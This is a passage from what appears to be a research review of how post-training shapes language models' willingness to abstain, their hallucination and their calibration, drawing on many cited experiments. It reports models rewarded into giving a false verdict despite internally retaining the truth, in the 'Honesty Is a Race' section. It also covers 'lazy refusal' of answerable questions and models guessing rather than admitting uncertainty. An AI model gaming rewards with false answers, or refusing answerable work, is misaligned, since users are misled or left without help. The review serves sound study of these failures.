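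The two findings fit together if the model computes a signal for each question and compares it with a threshold shared by all questions. Training could then lower the threshold while leaving the signal intact. The signal would still indicate that a name was unfamiliar, but the model would answer anyway.

### Evidence that correctness is particular

Binary rewards teach specific facts slowly. As *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) explains, each reward carries at most one bit of information, so eight rollouts carry at most eight bits about a question. Picking one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, and eight rewards that are all zero carry much less than eight bits. Answering more often is simpler to learn because many questions reinforce the same behavior.

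Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the difference by planting secret codes in the training data of a small Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the answer, stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model happens to produce, and the model rarely produced the right ones. Even for a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were correct.

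The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with a binary reward on factual questions, without letting them reason before answering, and removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still rose from 21% to 34% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and models trained on one dataset usually improved on others too. Test accuracy should not have improved if learning to answer one question correctly never helped with others. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that training on rare facts enabled the model to produce common facts that it previously could not.

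Recall therefore seems to be partly a shared skill, but most of the improvement came from facts the models could already produce. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among questions the model initially failed, training fixed about 52% of those where 9 to 16 of the samples had been right, but only 6% to 13% of those where none had. Given 256 attempts per question before training, the models found most of the answers that training later made reliable. On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy, training hardly helped. These accuracy figures don't separate corrected errors from answers to questions the models had previously declined, so a greater willingness to answer could account for some of the gain.

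The strict version of the hypothesis, in which all questions share one disposition to answer but each fact is learned separately, is therefore false. It remains plausible that willingness to answer spreads across questions more easily than correctness does. None of these experiments tested this directly by measuring, in the same training run, how much training on one question changes both abstention and correctness on others.

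### What the account predicts

If the weaker version is right, abstention should fall early in a binary-reward run. Accuracy should jump slightly as the model attempts more questions, then climb more slowly as its answers improve. Gao and colleagues report that abstention dropped to zero early and accuracy rose steadily afterwards. This order alone is weak support, though, because abstention could also fall first if it were easier to unlearn on each question separately.

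Questions that the model never answers correctly provide a better test. They give no learning signal under a binary reward, so a model with separate dispositions should keep abstaining on them. If the disposition is shared, the model should start guessing on them and on unanswerable questions too. Removing the questions it never gets right from the training set would then make little difference, since they were not causing the loss of abstention.

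The starting model should also matter. Training penalises abstention only in groups that also contain a correct answer. If a model abstains only on questions it can never answer, its abstentions never appear in such groups and should survive. A model that sometimes abstains on questions it can sometimes answer correctly should quickly lose those abstentions.

Finally, lost abstention should be hard to recover by reinforcement learning alone, because a model that never abstains produces no abstentions to reward. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a purely binary reward, then switched to one that favoured abstaining on questions the model couldn't answer, but its abstention rate remained at zero.

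Under this account, some models can still finish training with fewer errors than they started with. If training continues and a model can learn to recall enough of the answers, improved recall can prevent more errors than the early loss of abstention added.

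## Experiments that measure abstention before and after reinforcement learning

Some researchers measure the effect of reinforcement learning on abstention by counting a model's abstentions before and after training, while others train copies of one model on different data and compare them. In most of these experiments, models trained with a binary reward almost never abstained, even on questions unlike those in the training set. But few of the researchers report accuracy before training, so it is often unclear how the drop in abstentions compares with the gain in correct answers.

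### Training on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, while wrong answers and abstentions earned nothing.

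Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, and ran for 200 steps, or about five passes through the problems. PPO compares each rollout's reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group average that GRPO uses, so it still discourages abstention wherever that network predicts some chance of success.

The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems, 1,032 factual questions (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had edited to make them unanswerable.

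In one edited problem, someone writes a run of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem states that the run starts at 1, so the erased number must be 7. The edited version omits this, so the number could also be 37, in a run from 27 to 44. The model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

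Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. These problems are unanswerable, so every lost abstention is a new error, and the model's error rate on this set rose by 22 points. Shi and colleagues report that abstention fell for all four models on all three sets. The drop on factual questions supports the shared-disposition hypothesis, because the training problems were all mathematics.

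However, each model abstained on at most about 20% of questions before training, averaged over the three sets. The reported reduction of more than 80% is relative to that starting rate, so the drop was at most about 20 percentage points.

### Adding unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues also trained copies of the models after replacing 10% of the training problems with edited, unanswerable ones, for which only abstaining earned the point. The table shows how often each model abstained on the three test sets after ordinary training and after training with the edited problems.

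| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Edited competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

After ordinary training, abstention was below 10% in all but one case. The edited problems raised it to between 70% and 99% for the three larger models but barely helped the smallest on mathematics. That model needed a larger share of edited problems. At 30%, its average abstention rate rose to about 90%. (The paper is inconsistent about Llama after ordinary training. Its text gives an abstention rate of about 20% to 25%, but its table gives 0% to 1%.)

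Training on the edited problems somewhat reduced accuracy on solvable ones. The next table gives the change in percentage points on five mathematics tests, recalculated from the reported accuracies because the paper misprints one difference. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell from 83% to 79%, a loss of 4 points, but the paper lists the loss as 1 point.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AMC 23 |
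|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −5 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −4 | −3 | −2 | +2 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points per model. The largest drops were on AMC 23, which has only 40 problems, so a 10-point drop there means four fewer correct answers. Accuracy fell further when edited problems made up a larger share of the training set. When they made up half of it, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

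The paper doesn't report how often the models abstained on solvable problems, so the losses could come from needless abstentions or from worse mathematics. The training data partly rewarded needless abstention, so some would be unsurprising. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and found that only about 87% had produced a valid unanswerable problem.

### Gaps in the evidence

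The study does not report accuracy before training, so it shows that ordinary training removed abstentions, but not whether accuracy rose by more or fewer points than abstention fell. It also tested abstention only on unanswerable questions, which are a poor guide to how a model handles answerable questions when it doesn't know the answer.

The 99% abstention rate on factual questions is also hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues didn't test any answerable factual questions. They take such results as evidence that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty, but a model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

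The grader counted a response as an abstention only if the answer box contained the exact phrase "I don't know". A response that explained what information was missing but put something else in the box counted as an attempted answer. Some of the measured decline in abstention could therefore reflect a stronger tendency to fill the box with a number, though a user who reads only the final answer would see the same result.

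Abstention rates can also depend heavily on whether the prompt tells the model it may abstain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to abstain but included this instruction in only half of the training prompts. When they removed it from every test prompt, the model answered all the unanswerable questions. Users rarely include such an instruction, so tests that do may overstate how often a model abstains in ordinary use, both before and after training.

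### Search agents

A search agent looks up information, often in several steps, before it answers, but a binary reward still favors guessing when the search fails.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version trained with GRPO to search and answer correctly. Both models received 80 questions that each required combining several facts, along with an instruction that allowed them to answer "I don't know". The following counts correspond to the reported percentages.

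| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33 | 32 | 15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41 | 36 | 3 |

Abstention fell by 15 percentage points and accuracy rose by 10, so the error rate rose by 5. This is one of the few comparisons that report enough to show abstention falling more than accuracy rises. But the model gave only four more wrong answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

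Even taken at face value, the result could be good or bad depending on the penalty for wrong answers. With one point for each correct answer, the model's score rose from 1 to 5 if a wrong answer lost one point, but fell from −63 to −67 if it lost three. If the model's other answers stayed the same, 8 of its 12 new attempts were correct. Some of the gain in correct answers probably came from better searching, in which case fewer of the new attempts were correct.

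Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained search agents on a larger scale and tried adding unanswerable questions as a remedy. All the agents started from the same Qwen model. Some went straight into reinforcement learning, while others first had a "cold start", meaning supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching and reasoning successfully. The table shows the averages on three sets of answerable questions.

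| Unanswerable share of RL data | No cold start: correct / wrong / abstained | Cold start: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% / 52.3% / 0.5% | 54.4% / 45.4% / 0.2% |
| 10% | 48.3% / 45.7% / 6.0% | 54.5% / 45.4% / 0.1% |
| 20% | 42.5% / 28.2% / 29.3% | 55.1% / 44.5% / 0.4% |
| 30% | 30.5% / 17.3% / 52.2% | 55.7% / 42.5% / 1.8% |

With the cold start, even making 30% of the questions unanswerable barely raised abstention, probably because the cold-started model never abstained in tests before this stage. There were then no abstentions to reward, as with Gao and colleagues' Llama model. Adding unanswerable problems may therefore work only while the model still abstains occasionally.

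Without the cold start, the agents changed much more. At a share of 30%, they abstained on more than half of the answerable questions, which Zhang and colleagues call a collapse into "lazy refusal". But this judgment depends on how heavily a wrong answer is penalized. Compared with training on answerable questions only, abstention rose by about 52 points and accuracy fell by about 17, so roughly a third of the abandoned attempts would have been correct. The net score improved from −5.1 to 13.2. The 20% share scored slightly higher, at 14.3, and its accuracy was 12 points higher than at 30%.

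### When reinforcement learning removes little

Models trained with a binary reward often end up almost never abstaining, as Wei, Yang and colleagues also found in *TruthRL*. But reinforcement learning didn't necessarily cause the whole loss. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang's cold-started agent got 53.0% of questions right and never abstained, so training it further with a binary reward couldn't reduce abstention. That training raised accuracy by about a point.

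Extensive reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce abstention on unanswerable questions to near zero. When Wang and colleagues tested MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, it abstained on 71% of the unanswerable factual questions and 41% of the edited competition problems. It also gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 47% of SimpleQA questions. It did so on only 2% of the easier trivia questions in TriviaQA, even though 61.5% of its answers there were wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't test the model before its original reinforcement learning, so it may have abstained even more beforehand.

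### Whether the model still has the information

If training only lowers a model's threshold for answering, the internal signs that it should abstain should remain after training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a related idea with a task in which the model had to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. One verdict always earned a partial reward, even when false, while the other earned a reward only with a valid justification. When the guaranteed reward was high enough relative to the model's chance of producing a valid justification, training led the model to give the verdict with the guaranteed reward almost every time.

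In some of these collapsed models, a simple classifier fitted to their internal activity before training could still recover the true verdict afterwards, so the models had changed their answers without losing the relevant information. The task involves false verdicts rather than missing abstentions, so this result supports the threshold account only by analogy.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found some evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken the internal signal that separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. They tried to predict from models' internal activity whether their factual answers were correct. Their predictions worked less well for models trained with reinforcement learning alone than for the starting models, but better for models that had a cold start first. The two studies used different tasks and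 models, so they could both be right. Whether a model has lost this signal or only lowered its threshold for answering matters for repair, because a developer can raise a threshold more easily than restore a lost signal.

### Rewarded false statements

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less willing to reject particular false statements. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied false statements that models make while reasoning towards a correct answer. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest but says in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. The grader checks only the final answer, so GRPO makes every word of the rollout more likely, including the false statement.

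The researchers trained six open models on TriviaQA and on questions about stories and articles that the models had just seen in additional pretraining. They used GPT-4.1-mini to extract false statements from correct rollouts, then made each statement an option in a multiple-choice question. Eight times during training, they checked how often the model chose the false statement. The model chose it 4.83 points more often on average after a rollout containing it had earned a reward. The rise was only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

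To test abstention, the researchers replaced one of the other options with "None of the above". The table shows how much more or less often the models then chose it, averaged over the six models and both sets of questions.

| Source of the false statement | Change in choosing "None of the above" |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that led to a correct answer | −7.2 points |
| Reasoning that led to a wrong answer | +7.9 points |
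| Reasoning on questions outside the training set | −0.1 points |

The values in the first row fell by 4 to 18 points for every model on both question sets. Those in the last row changed by up to 5 points in either direction, and the changes canceled out.

These results don't fit a general loss of willingness to abstain, which should have lowered the last row too. The effect depended on the statement and whether training had rewarded it. But choosing "None of the above" differs from saying "I don't know" because it asserts that the listed options are false, and it is usually the correct choice in this test. A model could become better or worse at spotting its own false statements without changing how often it declines open questions.

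After the researchers trained the models for another pass through the data, the models generally still chose the memorized false statements at least as often as they had just after the reward. This test left out the "None of the above" option, so it shows that the false belief persists, but not that the drop in abstention does. A small KL penalty reduced the memorization by only about half a point.

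Memorization was strongest on hard questions, where few rollouts were correct. GRPO's formula probably explains this. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven are correct, each has an advantage of only +0.38. A false statement in the only correct rollout is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly. Models also memorized false statements about as strongly when they had corrected them later in the same rollout as when they had not.

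### Error accumulation in long reasoning

Some researchers attribute hallucination in reasoning models to the long chains of reasoning these models write before they answer, since each step can introduce an error. This explanation doesn't refer to abstention. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe how a small early mistake can "snowball" into a confident fabrication. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar "avalanche effect" but don't test it.

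If each step of a model's reasoning had a 2% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 20 steps would be free of errors 67% of the time, and a chain of 60 steps only 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning makes chains longer, it could therefore produce more wrong answers even when the model abstains as often as before. But models sometimes correct their mistakes, so longer reasoning can also help.

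Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared several models with counterparts trained by large-scale reinforcement learning or on long reasoning examples. These counterparts hallucinated much more on three tests. Li and Ng examined the errors by hand and found that most stemmed from incorrect reasoning steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also attributes hallucination in reasoning models largely to false statements in their chains of reasoning.

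But a false step in the reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that no longer abstains may invent a fact to support its answer. In the blackboard problem, the unsupported assumption that there were 18 numbers was a reasoning error, but it also allowed the model to answer a question on which it should have abstained.

Yao and colleagues identified two more specific failures. In flaw repetition, a model tries several approaches that look different but share a mistake. In think-answer mismatch, its final answer doesn't follow from its reasoning. They found both more often in models trained only with reinforcement learning than in models that also had a cold start.

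### Separating the two explanations

Comparing a model's responses to the same questions before and after training can help distinguish lost abstention from error accumulation. The table shows the results expected from each on its own.

| Measurement | Lost abstention | Error accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | Falls | Need not change |
| Accuracy on all questions | Stays the same or rises | Falls |
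| Accuracy on questions the model attempted both times | Stays the same | Falls |
| Errors when the model answers without long reasoning | Remain high | Fall |

The second row shows that lost abstention can't be the only cause in some models. Yao and colleagues found that all three models trained only with reinforcement learning were less accurate on TriviaQA than their starting models, with one version of MiMo falling from 45.4% to 15.5%. Turning an abstention into an attempt can never reduce the number of correct answers, so error accumulation, flaw repetition or some other damage must have contributed.

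All four models trained with a cold start and then reinforcement learning became more accurate on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Yao and colleagues conclude that such models hallucinate less, but they measured only accuracy. Wrong answers can increase even as accuracy improves, as they did for ReSearch. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of full post-training on hallucination as unresolved, partly because of such mixed results.

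In the search-agent comparison by Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose while abstention fell, which fits lost abstention better than error accumulation. Errors could still have accumulated, because gains on some questions could hide losses on others, and a question-by-question comparison would show whether they did. The last row of the table also remains untested. Yang, Zang and colleagues trained models in a suitable setting, with a binary reward and no reasoning before the answer, but they didn't count abstentions separately.

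Rewarding true statements in the reasoning could test error accumulation more directly. When Ren and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after a cold start, its SimpleQA accuracy was 4.56%, compared with 4.04% without the extra reward. Without a cold start, the extra reward lowered accuracy from 1.74% to 1.34%. These small and inconsistent changes are weak evidence against error accumulation, because the extra reward applied only when the final answer was wrong. False statements that preceded a correct answer still received full credit, the case that Atmakuru and Goyal found harmful. The SimpleQA figures also exclude abstentions, so they don't measure whether the model became more willing to guess.

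For short questions, Wang and colleagues instead left the reasoning unsupervised and gave a small reward for abstaining. In one version of this training, MiMo-7B-RL's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 61.5% to 26.9%, while its correct answers rose from 36.5% to 43.3%. Long reasoning therefore doesn't stop a model from learning to abstain. But the result doesn't explain the original errors, because a model can withhold a doubtful answer regardless of why it is doubtful.

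Wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and most of the gain in accuracy came later. Gao and colleagues saw a similar order under a binary reward, where abstention vanished first and accuracy rose afterwards. Whether abstention rose or fell, the models changed how often they answered faster than they improved their answers.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, notes that comparisons between released models can't isolate a cause, because the models differ in data, rewards and training methods all at once. To test the effect of rewards, it proposes training copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards, keeping everything else the same and repeating each run. To test error accumulation, researchers would insert supported, unsupported and false premises into a model's reasoning and measure how often the model builds on them. If they also recorded abstentions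 in both experiments, they could estimate how much rewards and error accumulation each contribute to the rise in wrong answers.

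## What each stage of post-training does to abstention and calibration

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments above started from an already post-trained model, so they can't isolate the effect of the earlier stages. Zhang and colleagues' results with a cold-started search agent suggest that supervised fine-tuning may cause much of the damage. A better test compares checkpoints, copies of one model saved at the end of each stage. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this test with AbstentionBench, along with a better-known comparison between reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts.

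### How AbstentionBench tests a model

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions, ranging from web searches to medical cases and moral dilemmas. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. One of them, FreshQA, contains questions about facts that change. The researchers treated a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer had changed since the models' training data ended.

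They also made unanswerable versions of questions from GSM8K, the mathematics part of MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and GPQA (a science test) by deleting everything before the final question. They kept the original versions in the benchmark.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each response is an abstention. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and missed 17% of the abstentions they marked. Its input also includes the label for whether abstaining was correct, which could bias its judgments.

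The main score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Accuracy covers only answerable questions, so the difference between the changes in the two scores isn't the change in the error rate.

### Reasoning models and their counterparts

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models that their developers had started from.

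| Original model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → s1.1 | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 3 to 5. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes.

The developers of both reasoning models used supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning, although people often cite this result as evidence against reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so its tendency to abstain less may have originated there. Either way, supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to remove many abstentions.

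Part of the drop could come from the test itself. The researchers ended each model's reasoning after at most 4,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and inserted "Final Answer", which encourages the model to answer. The original models got no such prompt.

When s1.1 was allowed to reason longer, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall stayed flat on GSM8K and fell on another set of math word problems. OpenAI's o1 showed no steady trend. Its abstention recall on GPQA was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

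These models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. When the judge also read the reasoning, it counted more abstentions, but more of them were on answerable questions.

### The Tülu 3 checkpoints

Tülu 3 is a series of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The institute applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, and published a checkpoint after each stage. The table gives Kirichenko and colleagues' averages for the two sizes they tested, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

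| Checkpoint | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

RLVR was the only stage that lowered average recall at both model sizes, and it added almost nothing to accuracy. A binary reward should produce this pattern, but recall fell by only one or two points, much less than in the Hallucination Tax experiments. Differences this small between single checkpoints could be noise. Over the whole pipeline, recall rose by 7 points in the smaller model and 17 in the larger one.

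Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised recall on most question types, including questions with false premises and questions whose answers nobody knows. The exception was questions whose context lacks a needed detail, such as a word problem with a missing number. Recall on these dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, and the finished model abstained on them less often than the base model. They make up 12 of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets, which probably explains why the smaller model's average barely moved during supervised fine-tuning.

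Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this type. The data did include examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. Seven of AbstentionBench's subsets also come from CoCoNot, and none is about missing context. Some of the gains on other question types may therefore reflect practice on similar questions.

Base models also aren't trained to follow instructions, so the smaller model probably gained much of its 23-point rise in accuracy during supervised fine-tuning by learning to respond in the expected form. Its earlier failures to abstain may also have come from not knowing that form. Meta's own post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, which went through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, also had higher recall than the base models, at 66% against 44% for the smaller size and 64% against 49%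 for the larger.

In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of abstention on any question type, and DPO increased abstention overall. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the main cause of the loss in every pipeline.

### What supervised fine-tuning teaches about unknown facts

Supervised fine-tuning examples can include answers that the model doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that, because these answers are hard to learn one by one, the model learns a single blind guess that fits them as well as possible on average, then defaults to it on other unfamiliar questions.

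To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

They then trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it abstained more on unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but for randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions. Examples of abstention therefore have to match the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, and a dataset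 made for one model may be wrong for another.

The same explanation applies to reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, but abstained when there was no penalty for it.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also damage what the model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question repeatedly with ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested them on other questions.

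| Facts in the training examples | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model trained only on unknown facts did worst. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% when training continued for 50 passes. In mixed datasets, the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts also reduced the harm.

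Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not abstention, although researchers often cite their study as evidence that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. Their model stopped producing facts it had produced before, which increases errors even if its willingness to answer stays the same. Kang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about abstention.

### Teaching a model to stop partway

Replacing a whole answer with "I don't know" works when the question asks for a single fact, such as a birthday, but if only two sentences of a biography are wrong, it discards the correct ones too. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning method that removes only the wrong parts. The method splits the pretrained model's own responses into single statements or reasoning steps and checks them against known facts. It deletes the wrong ones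 or replaces them with "Unsure from Here", then fine-tunes the model on the result. A threshold sets how much content to give up for greater reliability.

At the strictest setting, the share of correct statements from a Llama 3 70B model rose from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, but its responses were only 53% as complete as those from standard fine-tuning. A user who wants a full draft to check might reasonably prefer the standard model.

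An earlier version of the paper, *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), compares the method with training on whole-answer abstentions. In mathematics, HALT scored 0.68 on a measure that combines completeness and correctness, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Whole-answer abstention averaged 0.53 and varied widely between runs.

Such training doesn't always work. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a study of questions about when things happened, supervised fine-tuning turned over-cautious models into overconfident ones. They answered too many unanswerable questions even when their training examples included abstentions. Reinforcement learning increased correct abstentions on the easier questions more than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model avoided abstaining on the harder ones.

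### Whether preference training punishes doubt

Preference training could reduce abstention if people or reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in preference datasets that developers used to train an open reward model. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones. The difference is small, and some of it may not be bias, since writers may hedge more when their answers are worse.

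Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model trained on these datasets questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of a reply. It scored plain openings such as "The answer is" at 4.03 on average, emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the base and supervised versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained with human feedback did the reverse.

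Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues used and the leader of a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others direct. A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer higher than a direct wrong one, but overall all five scored the direct version higher. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer wasn't, the models' accuracy at picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%.

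The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found and removed a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. The corrected models preferred direct answers when they could tell which answer was right and hedged answers when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar result when confidence was expressed as a number instead of through hedging. Reward models gave the same response a higher score when it came with a higher confidence rating, even if raters had rejected the response.

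All three studies concern hedges or stated confidence, and a hedged answer is still an attempt. None tested how reward models score a plain "I don't know" against a wrong answer. Recall on AbstentionBench rose by 10 points at both sizes during Tülu 3's preference training. A strong bias against doubt should have lowered it, because the benchmark counts clear expressions of uncertainty as abstentions. Preference data can evidently also reward abstention, for example when raters prefer a response that points out a false premise. The bias against hedging is well supported, but its effect on abstention depends on what else the data contains.

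### Calibration since GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration. It plots the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions against how often those answers were right. A perfectly calibrated model's results would lie on the diagonal. GPT-4's results were close to the diagonal before post-training and further from it afterwards.

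Developers have mostly stopped publishing such curves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. The recent evidence therefore comes mainly from smaller open models.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the damage to calibration. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each of many questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch. Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective, but DPO and reinforcement learning don't, so they lack this correction.

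To test this explanation, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. A Mistral 7B base model and its supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was much too confident. The explanation applies only when a model can predict its likely answer before it starts to write. Base models that reasoned step by step through math problems were also badly calibrated, usually underconfident.

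*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data by measuring how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score was 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.809 after GRPO and 0.785 after DPO, where 0.5 is chance. The original model had already gone through GRPO, so the 0.879 suggests that supervised fine-tuning can repair some of the damage.

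Two other studies also found overconfidence after GRPO. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that a measure of overconfidence in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on competition mathematics during training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left the models overconfident. The paper's explanation is that nearly all the rollouts already put a high probability on their final choice, so training had no better-calibrated ones to reinforce.

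Supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee useful confidence, however. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes a Qwen model fine-tuned on long, correct solutions to mathematics problems. The model's confidence before it began to reason was almost useless for judging a problem's difficulty, averaging 0.526 on the same scale.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, defined as wrong answers to which the model assigned an average probability of at least 95% per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.018 to 0.262 after post-training.

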